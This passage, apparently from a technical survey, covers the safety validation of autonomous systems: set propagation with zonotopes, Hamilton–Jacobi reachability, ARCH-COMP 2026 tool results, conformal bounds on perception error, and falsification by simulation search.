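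The next step rotates this larger box, including the corners that the real system never reaches, and encloses the result in a new box. After eight steps, a full turn, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide and has 256 times the area. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. Shorter steps make it worse here, with 100 steps of 3.6° widening the box about 370-fold over the same turn.

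Zonotopes avoid the problem for linear maps. If a matrix A describes the step, then

A(c + a₁g₁ + … + a_m g_m) = Ac + a₁Ag₁ + … + a_m Ag_m.

The program multiplies the centre and each generator by A, which gives exactly the true set. After eight rotations the generators are back in their starting positions. Adding a disturbance is also exact if its set is a zonotope, since the program only appends the disturbance's generators to the list. With a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each variable at every step, the true set after a full turn extends 1.97 from the centre. Computing with zonotopes gives this value, whereas computing with boxes gives 19.6.

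But the list of generators keeps growing. In this example, 1,000 steps would leave 2,002 generators. Tools therefore limit the number and replace some of the generators with a box, which brings back a little wrapping. In a traffic problem with ten variables, Geretti and colleagues report that a limit of 20 generators per variable was enough for CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis. A smaller but more strongly nonlinear problem, two coupled oscillators, needed 100 per variable.

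### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* assigns a number to every state and obtains the backward reachable set from its sign. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, which for the braking car is the gap. Let the equations of motion be ẋ = f(x, d), where d is the disturbance. The controller is part of f, because validation holds it fixed. The value of state x at time t is

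V(x, t) = the minimum, over all disturbances and all times s from t to T, of ℓ(x(s)).

The value of a state is the smallest margin that any disturbance can force before time T. If the rule is that the gap must stay positive, this value is the worst robustness of any run from that state. States with a negative value are unsafe.

The value satisfies the equation

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + min_d ∇V · f(x, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

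Neither term inside the outer braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the first is zero, the smallest margin is the current one. If the second is zero, the worst moment may still be to come, and the value stays constant under the worst-case disturbance. At the final time the value equals the margin, so a program starts there and works backwards in time.

For the car in its braking phase, with enough time to stop, the solution is the spare gap from the earlier proof, g − v²/(2B), where B is the lowest braking rate allowed. Its gradient is (1, −v/B) and the state changes at the rate (−v, −b), so the inner expression is −v + vb/B. The minimum of this expression over b ≥ B is zero, as the equation requires.

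Few systems have such a formula. Engineers usually store V on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and six need 10¹². At eight bytes per cell, six variables take eight terabytes for a single moment. A quadrotor model with twelve variables would need 10²⁴ cells. The grid also introduces numerical errors, so a slightly positive value is not a proof unless the engineers have bounded those errors. Some researchers train a neural network to represent V instead, which saves memory but makes the errors harder to bound.

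The method handles curved and disconnected unsafe sets without requiring the user to choose a shape for them. It can also help engineers design a controller if they add a maximum over the controller's actions to the equation. For validation, it is probably most useful for models with very few variables, where one computation can cover every starting state.

### Cutting the state space into cells

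Another approach uses model checking. Engineers divide the state space into finitely many cells, and a program draws an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first can reach some state in the second in one step. The program can find these arrows by propagating each cell as a set. A model checker then looks for a path from a starting cell to an unsafe one. If there is no such path, the original system is safe, because every real run corresponds to a path through the cells.

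However, a path may not correspond to any real run. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s², a step lasts one second, and one cell contains all speeds from 10 up to 20 m/s. A car at 19 m/s slows to 13 m/s and stays in that cell, so there is an arrow from the cell to itself. The model checker can follow this arrow forever, producing a path in which the car stays in the 10–20 m/s range and drives into the obstacle. A real car at 13 m/s would slow to 7 m/s on the next step and leave the cell.

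With cells 5 m/s wide, a drop of 6 m/s always leaves the cell, and the false path disappears. Automatic methods split cells this way wherever a false counterexample appears. The number of cells grows with the dimension, as the number of points in a grid does, although refinement can leave cells large where precision doesn't matter. Researchers have applied backward reachability over cells to ACAS Xu, the aircraft advisory networks from the verification benchmarks.

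### What no algorithm can decide

Many autonomous systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. The standard model for such systems is a *hybrid automaton*, which has finitely many modes, a set of differential equations for each, and conditions under which the system may switch between modes and reset its variables. A thermostat is a simple example, with one equation for the temperature while the heater is on and another while it is off.

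Reachability is undecidable for general hybrid automata, which means no algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given automaton can reach a given unsafe set. The proof constructs a hybrid automaton that imitates a computer program. Two continuous variables store two counters, which are enough to imitate any program, and a third variable makes the automaton spend one unit of time in each mode. The automaton reaches a certain mode if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

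In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya identified part of the boundary between models for which reachability is decidable and those for which it is not. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, in which every variable is a clock. It is also decidable for initialised rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate lies in a fixed range and the variable resets whenever a switch changes that range. For slightly more general models, it is undecidable.

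Despite this result, engineers can still prove that particular systems are safe, as the braking car shows. They can also use algorithms that sometimes return "unknown", as set propagation does when an over-approximation touches the unsafe set. A time limit alone doesn't make the general problem decidable, because an automaton can switch infinitely many times in a finite period, as an idealised bouncing ball does when its bounces get shorter. But if engineers also limit the number of switches and the range of the variables, and accept an answer of either "safe" or "unsafe after a tiny change to the model", there are algorithms that always finish for a very wide class of equations. These algorithms may still take far too long, and in practice computing time is usually a more serious limit than undecidability.

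### What the tools managed in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition in which developers run their tools on shared problems, though the organisers do not rank the tools. Geretti and colleagues report on six tools for nonlinear systems. Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach propagate sets, KeYmaera X is the theorem prover described earlier, and PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates. The table gives the set-propagation tools' times in seconds for six of the seven problems, with a dash where a tool produced no result.

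| Problem | Variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey, with a mode boundary | 2 | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Chemical reaction, hardest setting | 3 | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme model, largest starting set | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
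| Car following a planned path in traffic | 10 | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |

None of these problems has more than ten variables. Linear systems are much easier, because zonotopes pass through a linear map without error. One problem in the competition's linear category, a beam clamped at one end, has 200 to 2,000 variables (Althoff, 2026).

The times aren't always for proving the same claim. In the traffic problem, errors in steering and acceleration may change from moment to moment, but JuliaReach can only model them as unknown constants. Its 32-second proof therefore doesn't cover an error that pushes the car left and then right, whereas CORA's slower proof does. DynIbex's time for the oscillator problem is for a partial worst-case analysis that fixes one starting variable at a time at an extreme value. Geretti and colleagues give a time of 571 seconds for CORA on the same problem but also write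 that it did not finish. The statement that it did not finish is probably left over from their report on the previous year's competition, where it appears word for word.

Ariadne's three missing results have different causes. It doesn't yet support the kind of control input that the traffic problem uses, and on the oscillators it would have had to split the starting set too many times. In the rendezvous problem, the spacecraft may abandon its approach at any moment between minutes 120 and 150. A tool must follow the states that switch at each of those moments, and Ariadne has no way to merge them, so it ended up with too many to handle.

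In the enzyme model, enlarging the starting set affected DynIbex much more than JuliaReach. When the range around each starting value grew from ±0.01 to ±0.1, DynIbex's run time rose from 12 to 1,820 seconds, even with the larger set split into 64 pieces, and its final range for one variable became about 200 times wider. JuliaReach took about a second in both cases, and its range became only ten times wider. So the choice of method can matter more than the number of variables.

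The two proof tools performed very unevenly. PRoTECT found barrier certificates for the enzyme model in 4.4 seconds, and these cover all future time, not just the required 20 time units. KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds to prove that the total concentration in the chemical reaction never changes, whatever the reaction rates. But on a simplified version of the oscillators, it covered only the first 0.1 of the required 7 time units. A theorem prover can beat hours of set propagation when a short algebraic argument exists, but it seems to help little otherwise.

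JuliaReach made the largest improvement over the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) in the first two problems of both reports, cutting its time on the hardest chemical setting from 3,810 to 217 seconds. But DynIbex slowed from 357 to 573 seconds on the traffic problem, and KeYmaera X lost its 2025 traffic result because of a bug that its developers introduced while moving it to a new version of its programming language.

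In *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) judged five of the six nonlinear tools repeatable, and KeYmaera X is not in their list. Repeatability means someone else can run the software and get the same output, so a repeatability check would not expose a bug that makes a computed set too small every time.

### Neural networks in the loop

When the controller is a neural network, the program alternates between bounding the network's outputs over the current set of states, using methods like those for isolated networks, and computing how the physical system can evolve until the controller next reads its sensors. The main danger is losing track of which command goes with which state.

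Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, and at every step the controller issues the command −0.5x, which is added to x, so the state halves. A program that stores only the command's range, −0.5 to 0.5, will pair x = 1 with a command of +0.5 and compute that the state may reach 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends to about 58, while the true range extends to 0.001. Modern tools therefore represent the command as a function of the state, plus an error term.

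*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 systems with such controllers. One of them, CROWN-Reach, builds on the network verifier α,β-CROWN. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons, and the systems at most 12 state variables. The table shows some results for three of the tools.

| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
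|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unsettled | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unsettled |
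| Airplane | 12 | unsafe, 6.8 s | unsafe, 6.1 s | unsafe, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unsettled | no result | unsettled |

The cruise-control problem is the most similar to the braking car. The car ahead suddenly slows, and the controlled car must stay at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel behind it. The proofs cover the first five seconds. The airplane controller is unsafe, and the tools can show this by simulating one bad starting state. CORA and JuliaReach also compute a reachable set around that simulated run, which rules out a numerical error as the cause of the violation.

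For the quadrotor, JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers shrank the starting range of six variables by a factor of 100 each, which left a trillionth of the original volume. CROWN-Reach proved it for the full set by splitting the set into 1,024 pieces, and CORA did so in half a minute.

No tool proved the docking property for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, which rises with the spacecraft's distance from its target. CORA's simulations look stable, but its computed set, in their words, "explodes over time". The starting set also leaves little margin, because its fastest state at the closest distance is only 0.007 m/s below the limit. JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the starting speeds, which raises the margin to about 0.2 m/s.

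The other problem without a full proof is balancing a pole on a cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and must hold the pole almost still between seconds 8 and 10, so a verification program has to analyze the network up to 500 times. CORA proved the property with each starting range cut to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume of starting states.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. Developers trained one of the two navigation controllers on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. For a system that needs a proof, training the controller this way looks more worthwhile than waiting for faster tools, provided the controller still performs well.

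The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, whereas the competition's controllers read their sensors at intervals. On a single pendulum, the other three tools proved the property and immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct, because immrax analyzed a different model. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues' table lists a violation for immrax, but their text describes the property as verified, so it is unclear which result immrax got.

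The result of an aircraft advisory problem also depends on the environment model. One aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending towards it at 22.5 feet per second. A network issues advisories, and the pilot may respond with more or less acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both tools found a violation if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

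## Reachable sets and perception errors estimated from samples

Set propagation works only on equations that a program can bound. Developers often have a simulator too complicated for this, or a system that steers by camera images, which no equation describes. They can still run the system many times and record where it goes. From those records they can't cover every run, but they can estimate an upper bound on how often a new run will depart from the recorded pattern.

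### Estimating a set from simulated endpoints

To estimate the reachable set at time T, an engineer draws starting states at random, simulates the system from each one and records the endpoints. A disturbance that stays constant during a run, such as the braking rate, can count as part of the starting state. The endpoints are isolated points, so the engineer also needs a rule for filling in the space around them.

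- The *convex hull* is the smallest convex region that contains all the endpoints. It fills any holes in the true set and joins separate pieces.
- A *union of balls* places a ball of radius h around each endpoint. It can follow curved or disconnected sets, but it may reach up to h beyond the true set however many samples there are.
- *Scenario optimisation* starts from a family of shapes, such as boxes or ellipsoids, and finds the smallest one that contains every endpoint.

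For convex problems, which include fitting a box, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, quote the sample size

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

where d is the number of values that the optimiser can adjust. With this many independent endpoints, the engineer can claim with confidence 1 − δ that a new endpoint lands outside the box with probability at most ε. This kind of claim is a *coverage guarantee*. A box has two adjustable values per dimension, so for ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence the formula gives 13,992 endpoints in two dimensions and 53,992 in twelve.

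A held-out check, in which the engineer fixes the set and then simulates fresh runs, usually needs fewer simulations. If 2,995 fresh endpoints all land inside the set, the clean-trials bound gives the same guarantee. This number doesn't depend on the dimension or on how the engineer obtained the set, because each endpoint is only counted as inside or outside. If any endpoint lands outside, the engineer can't enlarge the set to include it and then reuse the same endpoints for the check.

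Both guarantees cover only time T. To cover a whole run, the engineer can estimate a set for every time step and count a new run as a miss if it falls outside the set for any step.

### Missed probability and missed distance

An estimated reachable set can miss very little probability and still be far too small. Suppose the braking car reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, as in the worst case above. On most roads it brakes at 6 to 8 m/s² and stops after 37.8 to 47.0 m. One stop in 5,000 is on ice, where it brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 83.75 m. An estimated set running from 37.8 to 47.0 m misses only 0.02% of the probability, yet it is nearly 37 m too short. If the obstacle is 50 m away, the car hits it on every icy stop. A check with 2,995 fresh runs has a 55% chance of including no icy stops.

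Liu and colleagues therefore study a stricter measure, the *Hausdorff distance*. This is the largest distance from any point of either set to the other set, so it penalises both missing regions and added ones. They ask how many samples keep it below some r, under these conditions:

- The equations of motion don't change with time, and the distance between two runs grows by at most a factor e^(LT) by time T. The constant L limits how sharply the motion varies from one state to the next.
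- The starting set has no thin spikes. Every point of it lies in some ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set.
- The samples are independent, and the sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in the starting set.

Let n be the number of dimensions and R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. When r is small enough compared with r₀, and r₀ is at most R/4, Liu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee accuracy r with confidence 1 − δ on all such systems from fewer than

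e^(nLT) Rⁿ / (2^(n+1) rⁿ) × ln(1/(2δ))

samples. They also give a number that is always enough for the sampled endpoints to come within r of every point in the true set. The table shows both for LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, with uniform sampling.

| Dimensions | Samples needed in the worst case, at least | Samples always enough to cover the set | Clean held-out runs for 0.1% missed probability |
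|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 163,000 | 2,995 |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 2,995 |
| 12 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2,995 |

As r shrinks, the two bounds grow in nearly the same way, but the gap between them widens about eightfold with each added dimension. Neither bound is practical for a twelve-dimensional system. The last column stays at 2,995 because it applies to a much easier problem.

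The proof of the lower bound uses two starting sets, each a large ball with one small hole in a different place. The motion stretches both sets, so the holes are more than 2r deep by time T. Only a sample from one of the two holes can show which set is the true one, and such a sample is extremely rare in twelve dimensions.

An engineer who filled in both holes would get a Hausdorff distance above r but would miss no reachable state, so for a safety check the estimate would only be too cautious. The proof shows that with fewer than 4.6 × 10¹³ samples, no method can avoid both leaving out reachable regions and adding unreachable ones for every system in the class. It doesn't show that a cautious estimate needs that many samples.

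The bound is also a worst case. It describes motion that stretches the set in every direction, and far fewer samples may be enough when a controller draws states together. But sampling that rarely visits the edge of the starting set increases the error. Liu and colleagues tested this on a disc that the motion stretches in one direction. The mean error of one estimator was 0.007 with a million uniform samples and 0.18 with a density that fell steeply to zero at the edge.

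Engineers who know a Lipschitz constant L of the system's dynamics can turn samples into a proof. They simulate a grid of starting states for time T and expand each endpoint into a ball whose radius is e^(LT) times the distance from the grid point to the furthest state it represents. Together, the balls over-approximate the set of states reachable at time T. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, and a value of L estimated from samples may be too small, which would invalidate the proof.

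### Choosing samples adaptively

The lower bound covers only independent samples, so choosing each new sample based on earlier ones might do better. Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds an angle and a speed, so the arms have four, six and eight state variables. The adaptive method, a heuristic by Lew and Pavone, shifts the starting states to move new endpoints away from the centre of those already simulated. Every simulated endpoint counts towards the sample limit.

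The error fell roughly as a power of the number of samples. The fitted powers imply the following costs of halving it.

| State variables | More samples needed to halve the error, uniform | More samples needed to halve the error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

With 3,000 samples, adaptive sampling reduced the error by 39% for the two-link arm and 31% for the four-link arm. With three samples or fewer it sometimes increased the error, because it concentrated on a few extreme directions before it had covered the rest.

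Adaptive sampling improved the power itself at every size Liu and colleagues tested, so they understate their result when they summarise it as an improvement in the constants but not in the scaling. But adaptive sampling didn't remove the steady worsening as the arm gained links. Whether a better adaptive method could remove it is an open question, because no lower bound covers such methods.

### Certifying a learned value function

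A neural network can store the Hamilton–Jacobi value function in place of a grid and also learn a policy for controlling the system, but it may give a dangerous state a positive value. Smith and colleagues use sampling to decide where to trust such a policy.

The example is a simulated race between two drones, each with three position and three velocity variables. The controlled drone must get ahead of its opponent on the way to a narrow gate, while avoiding the gate's edges and the air the opponent pushes downwards. A state's value is positive if the drone can reach its target from that state without breaking these rules.

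The check first measures how quickly nearby runs separate. A program picks a random starting state and a second one close to it. It runs the learned policy from the first state and replays the same commands from the second. Over 158 such pairs, it records the largest separation at each step. To certify a new state, it simulates one run from that state and reduces each safety and target margin by the largest change this separation could cause. If the drone still succeeds with the reduced margins, the program certifies both the starting state and the states around it.

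The number 158 comes from the scenario formula with ε = 10%, δ = 0.1% and one adjustable value (d = 1). It doesn't grow with the number of state variables, because the program estimates only one distance per step. However, the certificate relies on the distances for all 30 steps at once, while the formula with d = 1 covers each step separately. With d = 30, the formula gives 739 pairs. The stated guarantee therefore seems to need more samples than Smith and colleagues used, though still few enough to simulate quickly.

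The 10% is a limit on the probability that a randomly drawn state is both certified and unsafe. If the program certifies only 20% of states, up to half of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee.

During a race, the drone follows the learned policy in certified states and otherwise switches to a slower controller that plans by simulating many possible commands. The drone can also enlarge the certified region by testing new states near the region's boundary. From 500 starting states, this combination won safely more often than the alternatives, including the learned policy alone. On a powerful workstation, however, it took an average of 126 milliseconds to compute each 100-millisecond step. The races also don't test the 10% bound because, as Smith and colleagues note, the bound holds for states drawn by the sampling procedure, and a drone in a race visits states at different frequencies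 than the procedure draws them.

### Why camera images resist proof

Engineers can write equations for a car's motion, but they have no formula for predicting which images the world will produce. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, point out that simple physical models of cameras and laser scanners leave out effects such as reflected beams. Generative neural networks can imitate more of these effects, but proofs about every pixel in a closed loop scale badly, and somebody would still have to show that the generated images match real ones.

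A common way round this is to describe the camera and its neural network only by their error. If the true distance is g, the network outputs y = g + v, where v is the error from all sources, such as bad light and blur. The proof then requires a bound on v but no model of images. Recorded data can supply that bound, but the final result is then probabilistic.

### The conformal quantile

*Conformal prediction* turns errors measured on sample data into a bound that the next error respects with a chosen probability. Suppose developers record nine stops by the braking car and note the largest distance error in each. In order, the errors in metres are

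0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 2.0.

The car then makes a tenth stop. If all ten stops come from the same conditions and their order doesn't matter, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds 1.3 m, the eighth-smallest of the nine recorded errors, only if it ranks ninth or tenth, so it stays within 1.3 m with probability at least 80%.

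In general, for N errors and a permitted miss probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, with

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% the car's developers must use 2.0 m. For 95% the formula gives k = 10, but there are only nine errors, so the data support no finite bound. They would need at least 19 stops.

The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Independent stops under identical conditions meet this requirement. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

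The 80% is also an average over possible sets of nine stops. A set with unusually small errors can produce a bound that is too tight. With nine stops and the eighth-smallest error, there is about a 20% chance that the bound covers less than 70% of future stops. This risk shrinks with more data. The earlier kind of coverage guarantee addresses it directly by stating a confidence of 1 − δ that the engineer's particular set gives a bound with the required coverage.

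### From an error bound to a reachable set

Suppose the braking car starts to react when its camera reports a distance of 50 m. With the 90% error bound of 2.0 m, the true distance is at least 48.0 m. The car needs 47.0 m to stop if it can brake at 6 m/s², so it stops with at least a metre to spare. The developers can then claim that the car has at least a 90% probability of stopping in time, provided the model of its brakes and reaction time is right.

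A reachability program does the same for longer runs. At each step, it computes every command the controller could give from the current set of states if the perceived value were wrong by any amount up to the bound, then propagates the states under those commands. If the error stays within its bound throughout a run, the real trajectory stays within the computed sets. If those sets contain no unsafe state, the failure probability is at most α. The true probability may be much lower, because an error beyond the bound doesn't always cause an accident.

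The bound must hold at every step of a run, and errors in successive camera images are closely related. One solution is to divide α among the steps. If α is 5% and a run has 90 steps, the bound may fail at each step with probability 0.056%, and a finite bound requires at least 1,799 runs. Another solution is to use the largest error in each run, as in the braking example, but then a single place where perception is poor determines the bound for the whole route.

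### Error bounds that depend on the state

Geng and colleagues observed that perception errors often depend on where the system is. They divide the states into regions and compute a separate conformal bound for each, based on the largest error that each run makes there. An evolutionary search chooses the region boundaries and how to split the permitted 5% among the regions. It favours tight bounds in regions that runs visit often or early, since an early error grows as the program propagates it. They then compute the final bounds from separate runs, because bounds computed from the runs used to choose the regions could be too tight.

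They tested this on two systems, with 4,000 runs each, half of them held out for a final check. The first, Mountain Car, is a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The second was a one-tenth-scale racing car that used a laser scanner to take a corner. The comparison method adjusts its bounds by time step. The table gives the total size of the computed sets over all steps, as widths for Mountain Car and areas for the racing car.

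| System | Error bounds | Total size of sets | Held-out runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | by state, 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | by state, 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Mountain Car | by time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | by state, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

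On Mountain Car, using seven regions made the sets 21% smaller than the best time-based result but took five times as long. Using two regions gave much worse results than time-based bounds. On the racing car, the sets were only 0.5% smaller, although the proven distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 cm and more held-out runs stayed within the bounds. Geng and colleagues describe the sets as significantly smaller in both cases, but that description fits Mountain Car far better than the racing car.

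Branching takes up most of the computing time. When a set of states crosses a region boundary, or when the controller might steer either way, the program has to follow each possibility separately. To reduce the number of branches, it groups similar ones and replaces each group with one larger set. With a limit of 25 branches, the program took 49 hours to prove that the racing car stays at least 9.0 cm from the wall. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and proved a distance of 21.0 cm. Raising the limit to 500 tripled the time without improving that distance.

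The network wasn't trained on blurred images, and Geng and colleagues present the blur as a test under changed conditions. But they computed the error bounds from blurred runs too. The result therefore shows that the method can handle a poor network whose errors developers have measured, but not that the bounds would hold for a kind of blur missing from the data.

### Testing whether a model fits a new environment

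In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check for such changes after the proof. They first divide the states into small tiles, collect many perception results in each tile, and count how often each estimate occurs. If 150 of 200 estimates are correct, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 81%. The intervals for all tiles, together with the known motion and controller, form an *interval Markov model*. This model represents every system whose probabilities lie within the intervals, and a model checker computes the lowest probability of success among them.

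They then gather data in a new environment. For each tile, they use Bayesian statistics to find a range of plausible probabilities for the new estimates, and compute how much of this range falls within the old intervals. If nearly all of it does, the old model probably still describes that tile.

In the first experiment, a simulated agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it perceives with noise. The model had 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. The checker guaranteed a success probability between 69% and 84%, depending on the starting position. The guarantee depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, halving the tile width raised it from 3.6% to 99.98%. The 99.98% is hard to reconcile with the 69–84% for tiles of the same width, unless the comparison used an easier starting position.

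Peper and colleagues then added a constant offset to the perceived waypoint. In four tests without an offset, the agent succeeded in every run and the conformance score was between 65% and 78%. In ten tests with offsets from 2.45 to 3.00, success fell to between 51% and 3% and the score was zero each time. The score separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because the researchers excluded smaller offsets, as they weren't sure whether those environments still fitted the model. Developers would most need a warning at those smaller offsets, before half the runs fail.

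The score is the median over all tiles, so up to half the tiles may fit worse. The theorem for new environments concerns the whole model, which means every tile has to fit at once. Even the lowest score of any tile, which Peper and colleagues call a conservative choice, is too high for this purpose. If each of 576 tiles independently fits with probability 99%, the chance that they all do is about 0.3%. The original intervals have a similar problem. As written, the algorithm divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, so 95% confidence in the whole model doesn't follow.

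They also applied the method to Mountain Car, with 1,008 tiles. The method guaranteed a 99.91% chance of reaching the top, but the two starting states they report are close to the goal, with the car already at or near full speed. Geng and colleagues started their car at rest in the valley, which is harder.

The median score is useful as an alarm because a value of zero clearly means that something has changed. A high value is much weaker evidence that the old guarantee holds in a new place.

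### What breaks these guarantees

The easiest mistake to make is treating related samples as independent. A run of 90 images isn't 90 independent tests, because glare in one image usually continues into the next. Suppose an error bound holds for 99% of individual images. The failures could all fall in 1% of runs or be spread across as many as 90% of them. The 99% figure is the same in both cases, but the difference is crucial for a closed loop. Developers avoid the problem by treating each whole run as one sample.

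An error bound, like a record of clean trials, may not hold when conditions change. A bound estimated in a simulator, for instance, applies to a real car only to the extent that errors in the simulator match those on the car, and checking this requires track tests. Developers can also change the conditions themselves by adjusting the controller after measuring the errors. The car then visits different states, and the old errors may no longer be typical. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most two percentage points, a 5% chance of exceeding the bound becomes at most 7%. But confirming that two-point limit requires data from the new conditions.

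The remaining weakness is that 95% coverage is an average over all runs, so the misses can all occur under the same conditions, even when nothing changes. If 5% of a car's approaches to an obstacle happen at dusk, an error bound could hold on every daytime approach and fail on every approach at dusk, and the developers could still truthfully report 95% coverage.

The regional bounds of Geng and colleagues only partly solve this problem. Their guarantee for a region counts every run that never enters it as a success, so it is weak for regions that few runs visit. Developers can compute a separate bound for dusk, which needs at least 19 dusk runs for 95% coverage, but they can't do this for every possible state. A claim about each state therefore needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the error can change from one state to the next.

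## Searching simulations for failures

Drawing runs at random is a slow way to find a rare failure, such as the braking car's crash on ice. Falsification uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one, so that successive runs come closer to violating the specification.

### One search, step by step

Negative robustness means a violation, so falsification can be treated as minimising robustness over the disturbance sequences that the environment model allows. The search stops as soon as a run has negative robustness.

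Take the braking car, 50 m from the obstacle. Suppose the environment model can vary its acceleration during the reaction time (0 to 2 m/s²) and its braking rate (4 to 8 m/s²). A common method, *simulated annealing*, makes a random change to the current disturbances and simulates the result. If robustness falls, the search continues from the new run. If robustness rises by Δ, the search continues from the new run only with probability e^(−βΔ), where the engineer chooses β. With β = 0.5, a search might go like this:

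| Simulation | Acceleration (m/s²) | Braking rate (m/s²) | Robustness | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 11.4 m | Starting point |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4.9 m | Lower, so continue from here |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 m | Higher, 17% chance of continuing from here; return to run 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5 | −3.2 m | Counterexample, so stop |

The search occasionally accepts a higher value because it could otherwise get stuck where every small change makes the car safer, even though a crash exists elsewhere.

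### Optimisers, trees and learned policies

Simulated annealing is an optimiser, and optimisers only need a simulator to accept disturbances and return one number. Corso and colleagues therefore recommend them when the simulator's owner wants to keep its internal state private. Optimisers do worse on long runs because there are more values to choose. A 100-second run with a new throttle setting every 0.01 seconds has 10,000. Engineers usually reduce this number by letting the setting change only every few seconds (every five seconds leaves 20 values), but then the search can't produce a quick pulse.

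Path-planning methods build runs piece by piece. A *rapidly exploring random tree* starts from the initial state and repeatedly picks a random target in the state space. It finds the nearest state already in the tree and simulates a step from there, using a disturbance that leads towards the target. It then adds the new state to the tree, so the tree gradually spreads into unvisited regions. The Stanford AI Lab describes a tree search that found failures of an adaptive cruise control. The failures involved complicated movements of the car ahead, which ordinary sampling would rarely produce. The simulator must be able to resume from a saved state or replay a run exactly. Trees also work poorly when the system can reach only a small part of the state space, because most random targets are then out of reach.

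Reinforcement learning trains a policy that chooses each disturbance based on the current state. The method only needs a simulator that can restart and step forward, and the simulator may contain randomness that the search doesn't control. Corso and colleagues warn that training can need many simulations and is sometimes brittle.

If a single simulation takes hours, all of these methods are too slow. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that search a fast approximation of the simulator instead. ARIsTEO fits a simple model to a few simulations, searches it for failures, and checks each one on the original simulator. If the failure doesn't occur there, the tool refits the model and tries again. FReaK computes the reachable set of its approximate model, finds the least robust trajectory inside it, and runs that trajectory's disturbances on the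 original simulator.

### Looking for the most likely failure

A search that minimises only robustness may return a crash that would never happen in practice. *Adaptive stress testing* therefore includes probability in the search. It treats the choice of disturbances as a decision process with a reward at each step:

- 0 if the state s_t is a failure, which ends the run
- −λ if the run reaches its time limit without a failure
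- log p(x_t | s_t) at every other step, where x_t is the disturbance

Corso and colleagues write the formula as a quantity to minimize, with a positive λ, so the logarithm needs a minus sign. The logarithms add up to log p(x), so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure.

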